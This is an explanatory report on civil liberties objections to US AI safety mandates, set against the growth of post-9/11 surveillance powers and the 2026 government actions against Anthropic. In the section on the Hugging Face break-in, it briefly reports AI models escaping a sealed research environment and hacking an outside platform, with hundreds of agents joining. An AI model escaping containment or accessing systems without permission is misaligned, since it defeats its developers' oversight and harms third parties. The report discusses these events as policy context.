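# Civil liberties critiques of government mandates for AI safety

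## What do AI safety mandates require, and what do critics fear?

An AI safety mandate legally requires companies developing artificial intelligence to reduce danger, for example by testing a model, reporting accidents or maintaining the ability to shut a system down. In the United States, most of these mandates concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which lawmakers usually identify by computing power, cost or tested ability. Three states have passed such laws, Congress is considering others, and in 2026 the federal government used older security powers against one developer, Anthropic. Civil liberties groups and libertarian think tanks have criticised many of these measures, warning that safety rules can give officials open-ended power, expose the public to monitoring and restrict speech.

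A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 percent of Americans think the country should set safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But "guardrails" could mean a document on a company's website or a ban on a whole class of AI, and a critic of the ban may not object to the document.

### The dangers, and who acts on them

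Frontier mandates target catastrophes rather than everyday errors. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that a new Illinois law defines a catastrophe as a model contributing materially to mass casualties or property damage by helping with weapons, attacking autonomously, or escaping its developer's control. Ordinary, useful capabilities can create risks of this size. For example, a model that finds security holes helps both the engineers who want to close them and the criminals who want to get in. For that reason, Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected partners, according to Frazier's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026). The case for a legal duty, rather than trust in the developer, is that outsiders would bear most of the harm while the developer holds nearly all the information about it.

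For many critics, who enforces a mandate matters as much as what it requires. Under the US Constitution, Congress writes the laws and the president carries them out through departments such as Commerce and Defense. This power to carry out the law, called executive power, involves a good deal of choice, because Congress often writes in broad terms like "national security" and gives officials discretion to decide when and against whom to act. A president can also direct the agencies by executive order, without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel the order. Courts can overrule the executive, though usually only after it has acted. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in June 2026 that if the country is to have an AI framework at all, the Constitution makes it Congress's job.

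### From a published plan to a ban

American lawmakers and officials have adopted or proposed seven main kinds of mandate. From lightest to heaviest:

1. Publishing a safety plan. Illinois will require large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, starting on 1 January 2027.
2. Reporting incidents. The same law obliges developers to report significant safety incidents, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.
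3. Outside testing. Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, a step beyond the California and New York laws, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor checks whether a company has kept to its own plan, which is a narrower job than testing a model for danger.
4. Approval before release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes it as requiring a licence before the company gave its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person.
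5. Shutdown orders. Bills on AI "kill switches" are before Congress, Newsweek reported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, applied the phrase to the June directive, after which Anthropic turned both models off for every customer.
6. Monitoring of users. The CHAT Act, a 2025 bill to protect children from chatbots, would impose age checks, and Reason's *The CHAT Act Won't Protect Kids, But it Might Break the Internet* (2025) warns that people would have to show government ID.
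7. Bans. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human ability.

The order reflects the burden on developers. User monitoring would rank differently by its burden on the public, since a company may find an ID check cheap while its customers may find it intrusive. Pre-deployment duties are any requirements a developer must meet before releasing a model, such as publishing a plan or getting government approval. A licensing regime is much stronger because nobody may release the product without permission. The United States has no general licensing regime for AI, although the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) cites a May 2026 New York Times report that President Trump was considering a veto over new models. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious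 incidents across the bloc, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the main guidance on that duty is not binding on companies or courts.

### Discretion, surveillance and speech

Critics often run several complaints together, and the complaints call for different remedies.

Critics also object to the discretion that officials have, a complaint Londoño (2026) makes most fully in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by Cato. A June executive order set up voluntary government evaluation of frontier models and disclaimed any licensing. When Anthropic then widened access to its models, the administration turned to export controls, which nobody in the industry had expected. The public never learned what standard the models had failed, or what later made them acceptable. Londoño argued that companies that see this happen will submit to the "voluntary"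 tests, so the country now has a "licensing system in disguise", with no published criteria and no appeal.

Londoño also said that an open licensing regime, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), would be bad policy but in some respects better than this. Congress would define the agency's powers, and the agency would have to publish its reasons and hear objections. The comparison is a little too favorable to the FDA, since Londoño also accused that agency of adding drug reviews for political motives. Formal procedure narrows officials' discretion but does not remove it. Still, officials can have more discretion under a light scheme backed by an unstated threat than under a strict statute with written criteria.

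Frazier, also writing for Cato, argued that people should be able to know the rules that bind them and adjust to them in advance, and that officials should act only where they have clear authority and treat like cases alike. An annual audit under a published statute can meet all of these standards. Approval before release is harder to reconcile with them because it gives officials so much leverage. The James Madison Institute argued that because the government can block a lab's revenue, an administration can extract concessions that begin with safety but extend to unrelated matters.

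The surveillance complaint is that a developer can obey some mandates only by finding out who its users are or what they do. Cato Institute scholars have objected that some state child-safety laws in effect invite AI labs to surveil users. Export controls can have a similar result. After the June directive, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider internal controls for evaluating users' nationality. Such controls are close to the know-your-customer rules that require banks to check and record who their customers are. Neither example comes from the state frontier laws, which mainly require developers to document their own conduct.

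Critics also fear that mandates could restrict speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, challenged export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish that the First Amendment protects computer code. In June 2026, it argued that the same concern applies to AI models because people need such tools to express themselves. Requiring approval before release raises the greatest concern because it resembles prior restraint, a government bar on expression before publication. The Center for Data Innovation pointed to the requirement that former national security officials submit their books for review. Even that narrow process has led to years of disputes over delays and cuts to legitimate speech.

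A law can also raise a speech problem without a licensing regime. In an analysis of a federal bill, the Cato Institute described how disclosure duties, "voluntary" standards and auditors with reasons to be aggressive could together push developers to narrow the lawful speech their models produce, even if no official censored anything. As a modest fix, Cato suggested keeping the standards content-neutral and tying them to a short list of catastrophic harms. Its argument is a forecast about incentives, which is much weaker evidence than an actual refusal to allow a model's release.

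| Mandate | Discretion | Surveillance | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Low if the statute lists the contents | None | Low; compels disclosure |
| Incident reports | Low if the statute defines an incident | Only if reports include user records | Low |
| Outside testing | Depends on who sets the standard | Only if testers see user data | Real if testers grade lawful content |
| Approval before release | High | Low, unless approval turns on who the users are | High |
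| Shutdown order | High | Low | High; removes a tool already in use |
| Monitoring of users | Moderate | High | High; deters anonymous use |
| Ban | Low if Congress draws the line, high if an agency does | Depends on enforcement | High |

Critics also complain about cost and delay. The Center for Data Innovation noted that federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while developing an AI model often takes months. That may be a good reason to reject licensing, but it is an economic one that would hold even if the reviewers were perfectly fair and never looked at a user's data.

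### Who holds which view

The two best-known civil liberties organisations in this debate both accept some regulation but have different concerns. EFF fears a government that decides which models people may have, but it conceded in June 2026 that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may ultimately justify limited rules if they are rational and evenhanded. The American Civil Liberties Union focuses more on the absence of rules. When two House members released a draft bill that would largely stop states from regulating AI developers, the ACLU objected that states must be free to protect their residents, and it counted AI safety laws among the protections at stake. In September the ACLU (2026) urged the Senate to reject a provision that would let companies seek waivers from financial regulators' rules for AI experiments, and cited AI leaders' own warnings of catastrophe. These positions do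 not amount to enthusiasm for frontier mandates, and ACLU of New Jersey's *Artificial Intelligence Threatens Our Civil Rights* (2026) argues that companies' talk of the "world-ending potential" of their products draws attention away from discrimination happening now.

Cato and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, start from a general distrust of regulation. Adam Thierer of R Street told the House Judiciary Committee that European regulation treats entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent", and R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) quotes his description of state AI laws as a patchwork of "fear-based red tape". They object to government discretion just as strongly when it is used against a company they disagree with. Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute disliked Anthropic's pro-regulation strategy, yet they called the June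 directive a "Sword of Damocles" over every lab, as R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* reported. Cato does support some legislation. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, wanted Congress to spell out the limits of agencies' existing powers. Londoño wanted a statute that covers only significant risks and subjects regulators to oversight.

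Safety advocates want binding rules because they do not think voluntary ones work. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said at an event on recent failures to contain AI agents that companies' voluntary reports had been insufficient and that the country needs mandatory incident reporting. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called a White House plan to block state AI laws "Mad Max for the AI industry" in ARI's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*. Not all safety advocates favour requiring approval before release. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) proposed a registration regime for frontier models. There is also an objection to licensing on safety grounds. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued, in an article carried by the advocacy group Encode, that many of the worst risks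 come from how companies use models internally. A barrier to release would not reduce those risks, and it would give companies more time with powerful models that no outside expert can examine.

A last group thinks government use of AI is the larger threat. EFF's Matthew Guariglia (2026) argued this before a House homeland security subcommittee on 4 June 2026, and treated opposition to AI-driven mass surveillance as the baseline for every other recommendation. Following one person used to take a lot of work, and nobody could go back and collect the movements they had missed. Now agencies can buy location data from brokers and obtain messages under Section 702, a foreign intelligence law that also sweeps in Americans' communications, and AI can combine this data without any prior suspicion of the person. Guariglia's example was a person whose web visits, social media activity and phone location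 together reveal which mosque they attend. Officials may then approve the system's conclusions without checking them, while classification and trade secrecy hide its mistakes.

Guariglia's remedies therefore bind the government. Congress should reform Section 702 and pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. (The House passed it in 2024, 219 to 199.) Agencies should disclose the software flaws they find instead of keeping them for espionage. Developers should stay free to release models without asking permission. Guariglia called limits on release "neither appropriate nor necessary" because the government can deal with the security risks by hardening its own systems. This is the weakest step in the testimony, because hardening systems works well against hacking but does little about a model that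 helps someone make a biological weapon, which is one of the harms Illinois had in mind.

Some people who are concerned about government use of AI also support strict rules for developers. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the president to get Congress's consent before deploying AI in designated high-risk areas.

By the summer of 2026, people in all of these camps were objecting to ad hoc executive control. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft bill that the ACLU opposed, described the June directive as "No law. No process. No oversight", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The camps disagree about what a statute should contain, above all whether it should let the government stop a release. Anthropic, the company subject to the directive, said that it should, through a process that is transparent,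 fair and grounded in technical facts. Guariglia's testimony rules out that power. EFF's later concession about limited rules did not settle whether such rules could ever keep a model off the market.

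## How did post-9/11 security powers grow, and is AI following?

The fear that officials will stretch a power granted for safety has a well-documented American precedent. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 (King, 2026, *Patriot Act turns 25*). The act widened the government's access to phone, business and financial records during terrorism investigations and removed barriers to sharing information between intelligence agencies and the police. Bush called it "carefully drafted and considered", but the ACLU complained the same day that Congress had held only one public hearing.

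Three of the act's powers have enough of a public record to compare the statute's text with how the government has used it: orders for business records under section 215, national security letters, and delayed-notice search warrants. A secret court approves the orders, an ordinary judge approves the warrants, and nobody outside the FBI approves the letters.

### Section 215: from hotel bills to phone records

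A 1998 law let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side, for access to records from airlines and other carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. The FBI also had to give specific facts suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or an agent of one. The Patriot Act dropped both limits. It let the FBI ask for "any tangible thing" and required it to show only that the thing was relevant to a foreign intelligence, terrorism or spying investigation, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

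From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) used section 215 to make phone companies hand over their records in bulk, including records of domestic calls between people nobody suspected of anything. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what anyone said. The government argued that the whole collection was "relevant" because it could help analysts find members of terrorist networks. That reading excludes very little, since almost any large set of records might contain something useful. The public learned of the programme only in 2013, when the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified documents about it.

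The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reviewed the programme with the help of classified briefings and reported in January 2014. It found that the programme had no viable basis in section 215 and had "shown only limited value", according to the findings reprinted in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*. The board could not identify a single threat to the United States where the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, so the public had given up privacy for almost no added security.

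The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in May 2015, holding in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) that section 215 had never authorised the programme. Judge Gerard Lynch, writing for a unanimous panel of three, called the government's reading of "relevant" "unprecedented and unwarranted", The Intercept (2015) reported. The judges left open whether the programme was constitutional and did not order the NSA to stop it. Judge Sack added in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al* that Congress could in effect overrule the decision by passing a new statute.

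Congress banned bulk collection under section 215 through the USA FREEDOM Act, which President Obama signed on 2 June 2015. The phone companies kept their own records, and the NSA could request only those linked to a particular identifier, such as a terrorist's phone number. In 2019 the NSA suspended this narrower programme and deleted the call records it had gathered.

Section 215 expired in March 2020, except for investigations that had already begun or that concern earlier offences. ODNI counted six business records orders in 2023, eight in 2024 and three in 2025, and it identified none under the 1998 rules that now govern new investigations, so all 17 relied on the exception. The three orders in 2025 had three targets but produced 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, up from 5,421 in 2023. That total shows how many people a few orders can reach, even with bulk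 collection banned. It is a poor guide to how many people the FBI suspected, because it includes everyone who was in contact with a target's accounts.

### National security letters

A national security letter is a demand for records that the FBI can issue without a judge or grand jury. It can cover phone and internet account details, lists of calls, bank records and credit files. Before 2001, only a limited number of officials at FBI headquarters could sign the letters. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General told Congress in 2007 that the Patriot Act extended that authority to the heads of the FBI's 56 field offices and let the FBI use the letters to get full credit reports in international terrorism cases. The only statutory test left was that the records be relevant to an investigation, according to the ACLU's *National Security Letters by the Numbers* (2007).

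The Inspector General counted 143,074 requests for information between 2003 and 2005, about half of them concerning Americans or permanent residents. In 2005 alone the FBI sent more than 19,000 letters containing about 47,000 requests, according to *Frequent Errors In FBI's Secret Records Requests* (2018), a news account of the audit. The FBI identified 26 possible violations of law or policy over the three years. The Inspector General then reviewed 77 case files and found almost as many more, none of which the FBI had reported. Officials suggested that the errors were not deliberate, which may well be true, but the FBI was approving its own demands and missing most of the errors when it checked them.

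The FBI's *Response to DOJ Inspector General’s Report* (2007) called the letters an "indispensable investigative tool" and noted that agents also use them to clear people and close cases. It added that the Inspector General agreed about their value. The case for the letters' usefulness is therefore much stronger than it was for the bulk phone records, and their growth alone does not prove that Congress was wrong to expand them.

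Their use has also fallen. ODNI reported that from 2023 to 2025 the FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 letters a year, containing between 29,203 and 37,267 requests. The average for 2003 to 2005 was about 47,700 requests a year, so the current rate is between a fifth and two fifths lower. The USA FREEDOM Act banned bulk collection through the letters and made it easier for recipients to challenge the secrecy rules attached to them. The FBI can still issue a letter without a judge's approval if the records it seeks are relevant to an investigation.

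### Delayed-notice search warrants

When police search a home, they generally have to knock and announce themselves, which gives the owner a chance to assert their rights. Courts allowed exceptions, for example where someone might destroy the evidence. Section 213 of the Patriot Act wrote delayed notice into statute. With a judge's approval, investigators may search in secret and tell the owner weeks or months later. Critics call the warrants for these searches "sneak and peek" warrants.

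The Justice Department urged Congress to pass section 213 so that it could investigate "without tipping off terrorists", EFF recalled. Privacy groups wanted a clause restricting the power to terrorism cases. EFF's Mark Jaycox told VICE News that they were told the clause was unnecessary because law enforcement would not abuse the power. Congress left it out. These "sneak and peek" warrants are available for any federal offence. Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing* describes how, by October 2003, the Justice Department had admitted to a senator that it used them in nonviolent cases unrelated to terrorism.

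Investigators carried out 47 of these searches between September 2001 and April 2003. Congress later required the federal courts to count requests, including requests to extend a delay:

| Fiscal year | Requests | Concerning terrorism | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 37 | 0.9% |
| 2011 | 6,775 | 31 | 0.5% |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 51 | 0.5% |
| 2015 | 14,801 | 83 | 0.6% |
| 2016 | 15,241 | 71 | 0.5% |

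The figures up to 2013 are from EFF's reading of the court reports, and the later ones are from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions*. In 2016, drug cases made up 82 percent of requests, and judges turned down 35 of the 15,241 requests. The total reached 32,282 in 2021 (U.S. Courts, *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2021*) and fell to 26,315 in 2023 (U.S. Courts, *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*). Drugs were still by far the most common reason.

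This is function creep, the use of a power for purposes other than the one that justified it, and the numbers are unusually clear evidence of it. But the investigators were following the statute. In 2005 the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, openly praised the warrants as a tool against both terrorism and "serious criminal conduct." Privacy groups predicted the drug cases in 2001, as anyone could have from a careful reading of section 213.

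### The 2001 authorisation for the use of military force

Congress moved even faster on war. Grimmett (2006) reconstructed the drafting in *Authorization For Use Of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks*, a Congressional Research Service report. On 12 September 2001 the White House proposed a text that would have let the president use force against the attackers and also "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". Key legislators rejected the second power because it would have let the president attack anyone in the world at any time without going back to Congress. Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that minutes before the vote the White House asked for wording that would extend the power to the United States itself, and that he refused. The exchange does not appear in the official record of the debate.

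On 14 September the Senate passed the narrower text by 98 votes to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. No committee had written a report on it. The House also voted down a motion to make the president report every 60 days on the use of the power.

Congress had therefore limited the president to using force against those who had planned, authorised, committed or aided the 9/11 attacks, or had harboured the people responsible. But it let the president determine who they were. Later administrations read the text as covering "associated forces", meaning groups that fight alongside al-Qaeda, although the text does not contain that phrase.

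*Presidential References to the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (Weed, 2018) describes how the Obama administration extended the authorization to the Islamic State, which had broken with al-Qaeda. In 2004 the government had decided that the group's predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, was part of al-Qaeda or associated with it. The group's later change of name made no legal difference. The administration argued that its split from al-Qaeda made none either, because the group had kept fighting the United States, and added that Congress had funded the campaign against it. None of these steps is absurd on its own, but together they turned a law about the 9/11 attackers into authority for a new war 13 years later.

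President Bush and his lawyers also cited the authorisation to use military force as a basis for electronic surveillance of suspected terrorists without approval from the surveillance court.

Some of the operations that followed would probably have gone ahead without the authorisation. Weed found that presidents, in their notices to Congress, relied mainly on their constitutional powers as commander in chief, and relied directly on the authorisation in only a few.

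### How the limits gave way

Section 215 and the force authorisation both contained limits, but the executive interpreted them, and for years nobody in a position to object could do so effectively. The phone records programme went before a court, but the court heard only the government's side, in secret, so nobody was there to make the argument that eventually persuaded the Second Circuit.

Secrecy also kept the question out of the ordinary courts. To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which roughly means showing that the thing they complain about has harmed them or is about to. Amnesty International and others challenged a different surveillance power and lost in the Supreme Court because they could not show that the government was watching them. The justices called their case a "speculative chain of possibilities". But the government kept the identities of its targets secret,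 so the people with the best grounds to sue had no way to prove it. For the phone records, that changed only after Snowden's illegal leak. The Second Circuit wrote that the plaintiffs in 2015 "need not speculate" about whether the government had their call records, as quoted in emptywheel's *2nd Circuit Rules Phone Dragnet Exceeds Section 215* (2015).

The use of national security letters grew mainly because they were easy to issue. Sending one took a signature in an FBI field office, and the bureau had good reason to send more because it was under pressure to prevent another attack. Delayed-notice warrants required more effort, but judges refused only about one request in 435 in 2016. Investigators may have brought strong applications, or section 213 may have given judges few grounds for refusing.

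The warrants suggest that secrecy was not solely to blame. Judges approved each one, the courts published annual totals, and the people searched eventually found out, yet use of the warrants in drug cases still grew. Publishing the totals was useful because it let critics prove they had been right, but it could not limit investigators to a purpose that Congress had left out of the law.

The warrants also show how a crisis can win votes for an existing proposal, as the 9/11 attacks did here. Officials had been seeking such a power since well before Islamist terrorism was a major concern, according to Outside the Beltway's *Most PATRIOT Act ‘Sneak And Peek’ Warrants Used In War On Drugs*. The same article quotes the journalist Radley Balko, who warned against legislating rashly in a crisis and advised readers to assume that any power granted to fight terrorism will "inevitably be used in other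 contexts".

### The Hugging Face break-in

On Tuesday 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped from a sealed-off research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By Thursday, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, were ready to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Homeland Security secretary order large developers to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Lieu cited the break-in as a reason for urgency.

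The two-day turnaround resembles 2001, when the White House had a draft force authorisation ready one day after the attacks, but Congress has been slower to pass bills this time. In 2001 it took three days to authorise force and less than seven weeks to pass the Patriot Act. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, shutdown bills are still before Congress, and only much lighter state measures have become law. The federal government has moved much faster when it did not need Congress, as with the White House's recent restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic models, which Lieu also cited.

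The bill was also less of a sudden reaction than its date suggests. Moran had introduced a bill on incident reporting the month before, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had unveiled a rival plan less than two months earlier, and lawmakers were already nervous about the hacking abilities of frontier models. As with the delayed-notice warrants, the shock advanced existing ideas. But it was a much smaller shock than 9/11. The break-in killed no one, and a bill with two sponsors has far less support than one that passes 98 to 0. The slow progress since July is therefore weak evidence about what Congress would do after an AI disaster with thousands of victims.

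The two cases differ most in secrecy. The NSA ran its phone records programme for seven years before a leak exposed it, while OpenAI announced the break-in itself. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, then published its own findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, including that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had joined the attack. The shutdown bill is also public. But the June directive against Anthropic looks more like the post-9/11 pattern, because its standard is unpublished.

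The standing problem should be smaller as well. A company that receives a shutdown order knows about it, can measure its losses, and can afford lawyers, while a phone customer in 2010 had none of those advantages. Still, a developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next release may decide not to sue, and then no court would review how officials interpret the law. Vagueness is the feature most likely to carry over. "Too dangerous" is no more precise than "relevant", and officials will have to decide what it means under pressure and with information that outsiders lack.

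Civil liberties lawyers connect the Patriot Act with AI, but their concern is usually different from the one raised by a shutdown bill. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU told King that the rapid adoption of AI makes it "increasingly urgent" for Congress to protect privacy and repair the harms of the last 25 years. Like Guariglia's testimony, this is a warning about governments using AI to watch people, not a prediction that a duty to test models would grow the way section 215 did. Balko's rule is more relevant to a shutdown bill because it would apply to any emergency power. It suggests that officials who can switch off a rogue model will sooner or later be tempted to switch off one they dislike for other reasons.

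The Justice Department views the precedent more favorably. John Eisenberg, its head of national security, told King that the Patriot Act mostly gave national security investigators "common-sense authorities", some of which criminal investigators had used for years. He also said that powers created to fight terrorism had proved essential for many other national security priorities. Critics would agree that the powers spread this way, but they call it function creep, while Eisenberg considers it a success. The two sides would probably disagree in the same way if a future administration used an AI shutdown power for a purpose that Congress never discussed.

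### Would calm rules prevent harsh ones?

Some supporters of AI safety laws argue that the way governments respond to disasters is a reason to write the rules beforehand, when lawmakers have time to hold hearings, define terms and listen to objections. After a disaster, lawmakers tend to vote for whatever is proposed, as they did in September 2001.

People who share this premise can want very different laws. A student writing in The Progressive in 2026 wanted crisis legislation "on the shelf", ready to pass as soon as it became politically possible, and legal authority set up in advance for the government to shut down a dangerous system. The student noted that California already required companies to report AI catastrophes, but no government body had the power to act on the reports. Law professor Peter Salib's *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025) defended a far milder law,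 New York's RAISE Act, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. That version of the bill required developers that spend at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and take "appropriate" precautions against "unreasonable" risks of disaster. Salib argued that if light laws like this one fail, the likely result is a worse law or none at all.

From a civil liberties point of view, the student's proposal carries most of the risk. A shutdown power in place before a crisis may be better defined than one Congress writes in three days, but officials can also start stretching it sooner. A duty to publish a plan gives them much less power to stretch.

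Frazier had objected that words like "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were too vague, a complaint that section 215 might seem to justify. Salib replied that every law has some vague terms, so the objection would rule out any law. The post-9/11 record gives Salib some support, because so much depended on who interpreted the words, and a vague term is far less dangerous when the person it is applied to can contest it. Nobody argued the other side when the surveillance court considered what "relevant" meant. Under the New York bill, the state's attorney general would have to sue the developer, which could argue in open court that its precautions were appropriate.

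Salib predicted no federal action on AI safety any time soon, because the Trump administration was openly hostile to the idea. A year later the same administration was using export controls to restrict frontier models. This undercut the prediction but supported Salib's underlying warning that without a decent statute the country may get something worse.

It is much less certain that a mild law prevents a harsh one. California's law did not stop the federal government from acting against Anthropic in June or the Kill Switch Act from appearing in July. But a state law about paperwork may be too limited to satisfy a Congress worried about escaping models, so this is not a fair test of what a federal statute could do.

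The history of section 215 is a better test, and the result is mixed. Congress had passed a narrow business records law in 1998, in calmer times. It did not protect anyone in 2001, because the Patriot Act loosened its terms, and having a statute to amend may even have made that easier. But when the looser version expired in 2020, the 1998 rules came back into force for new investigations. An AI statute passed before a disaster might be worth having just to provide reasonable rules to return to when emergency powers expire.

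### Do emergency powers ever shrink?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs gave the sceptics' reply its usual name, the ratchet effect. He argued that governments take on new powers in a crisis and afterwards give up some of them but rarely all, so the next crisis begins from a higher level. If Higgs is right, passing a moderate AI law now would raise the starting point for later laws without removing the demand for a harsh one.

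Some of the post-9/11 record fits this well. The force authorisation is still law after 25 years. Dixon (2026), in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, argues that successive administrations have stretched it beyond any reasonable interpretation, but Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, calls it "not terribly important today". Even if that is right, Congress has not repealed a law that has lost most of its importance. Requests for delayed-notice searches also grew, from a few dozen to tens of thousands a year.

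But some post-9/11 powers later shrank or lapsed. Congress banned the bulk collection of phone records, the NSA gave up the replacement program, and most of section 215 is no longer in force. The FBI sends fewer national security letters than it did in 2005. In 2024, Congress widened section 702, the foreign intelligence law, by adding international drug trafficking to the kinds of foreign intelligence the government could seek. The surveillance court approved its use for that purpose in April 2025, according to ODNI. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, and Eisenberg wants Congress to renew it promptly.

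Security powers can therefore be reversed, but it is difficult. Ending the phone records programme took a leak, a lawsuit, a critical report from a government watchdog and a new act of Congress, nine years after the NSA began using Section 215 for it. Section 215 and Section 702 also had expiry dates, so Congress could let them lapse by doing nothing. The force authorisation has no expiry date, and repealing it would take a vote that Congress has avoided for a quarter of a century. A permanent power to shut down AI models would likewise remain in force until Congress voted to repeal it.

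## Has the US government already used AI security as open-ended power?

No American statute gives officials a general power to shut down an AI model. But in 2026 the Trump administration used procurement and export laws from 2010 and 2018 to bar Anthropic's models from military work and then to drive its two newest models off the market. The government's reasons in the two cases were nearly opposite. In March the Pentagon objected that Anthropic put too many limits on the use of its model. In June the Commerce Department acted because officials thought a newer model's limits were too easy to get around.

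### A contract dispute becomes a security threat

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 and seemed happy with it until the contract talks. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of which is undisputed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. All along, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

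In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

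A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department wanted neither use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But a promise to obey the law does not rule out everything that people mean by mass surveillance, because agencies can legally buy Americans' data and have AI combine it. Anthropic pointed to this gap in its public answer, quoted in an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026), and Guariglia later described it to Congress.

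The Pentagon had a better argument about who should decide. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected to the uncertainty when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". An army cannot easily plan around a contractor's view of which lawful operations are acceptable. But that is a reason to switch suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do.

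At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company.

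A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier is a security danger, and it lets the government exclude that supplier from sensitive work. No American company had received one before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Hegseth signed the formal finding on 3 March, four days after announcing it. Its reasoning came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". It is hard to see why the Pentagon would be close to signing a contract with a company it truly expected to sabotage its systems.

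### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Congress had required challenges under one of them to go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in California. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which froze the measures while the California case went on. The D.C. Circuit refused similar relief on 8 April. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping judges from managing the military's AI supply during a conflict. MeriTalk reported that, as a result, Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything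 except their Pentagon work.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Section 3252, the statute in the California case, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read it as covering covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over its contract terms. Anthropic also had little means of sabotage, because it cannot access, change or turn off a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it.

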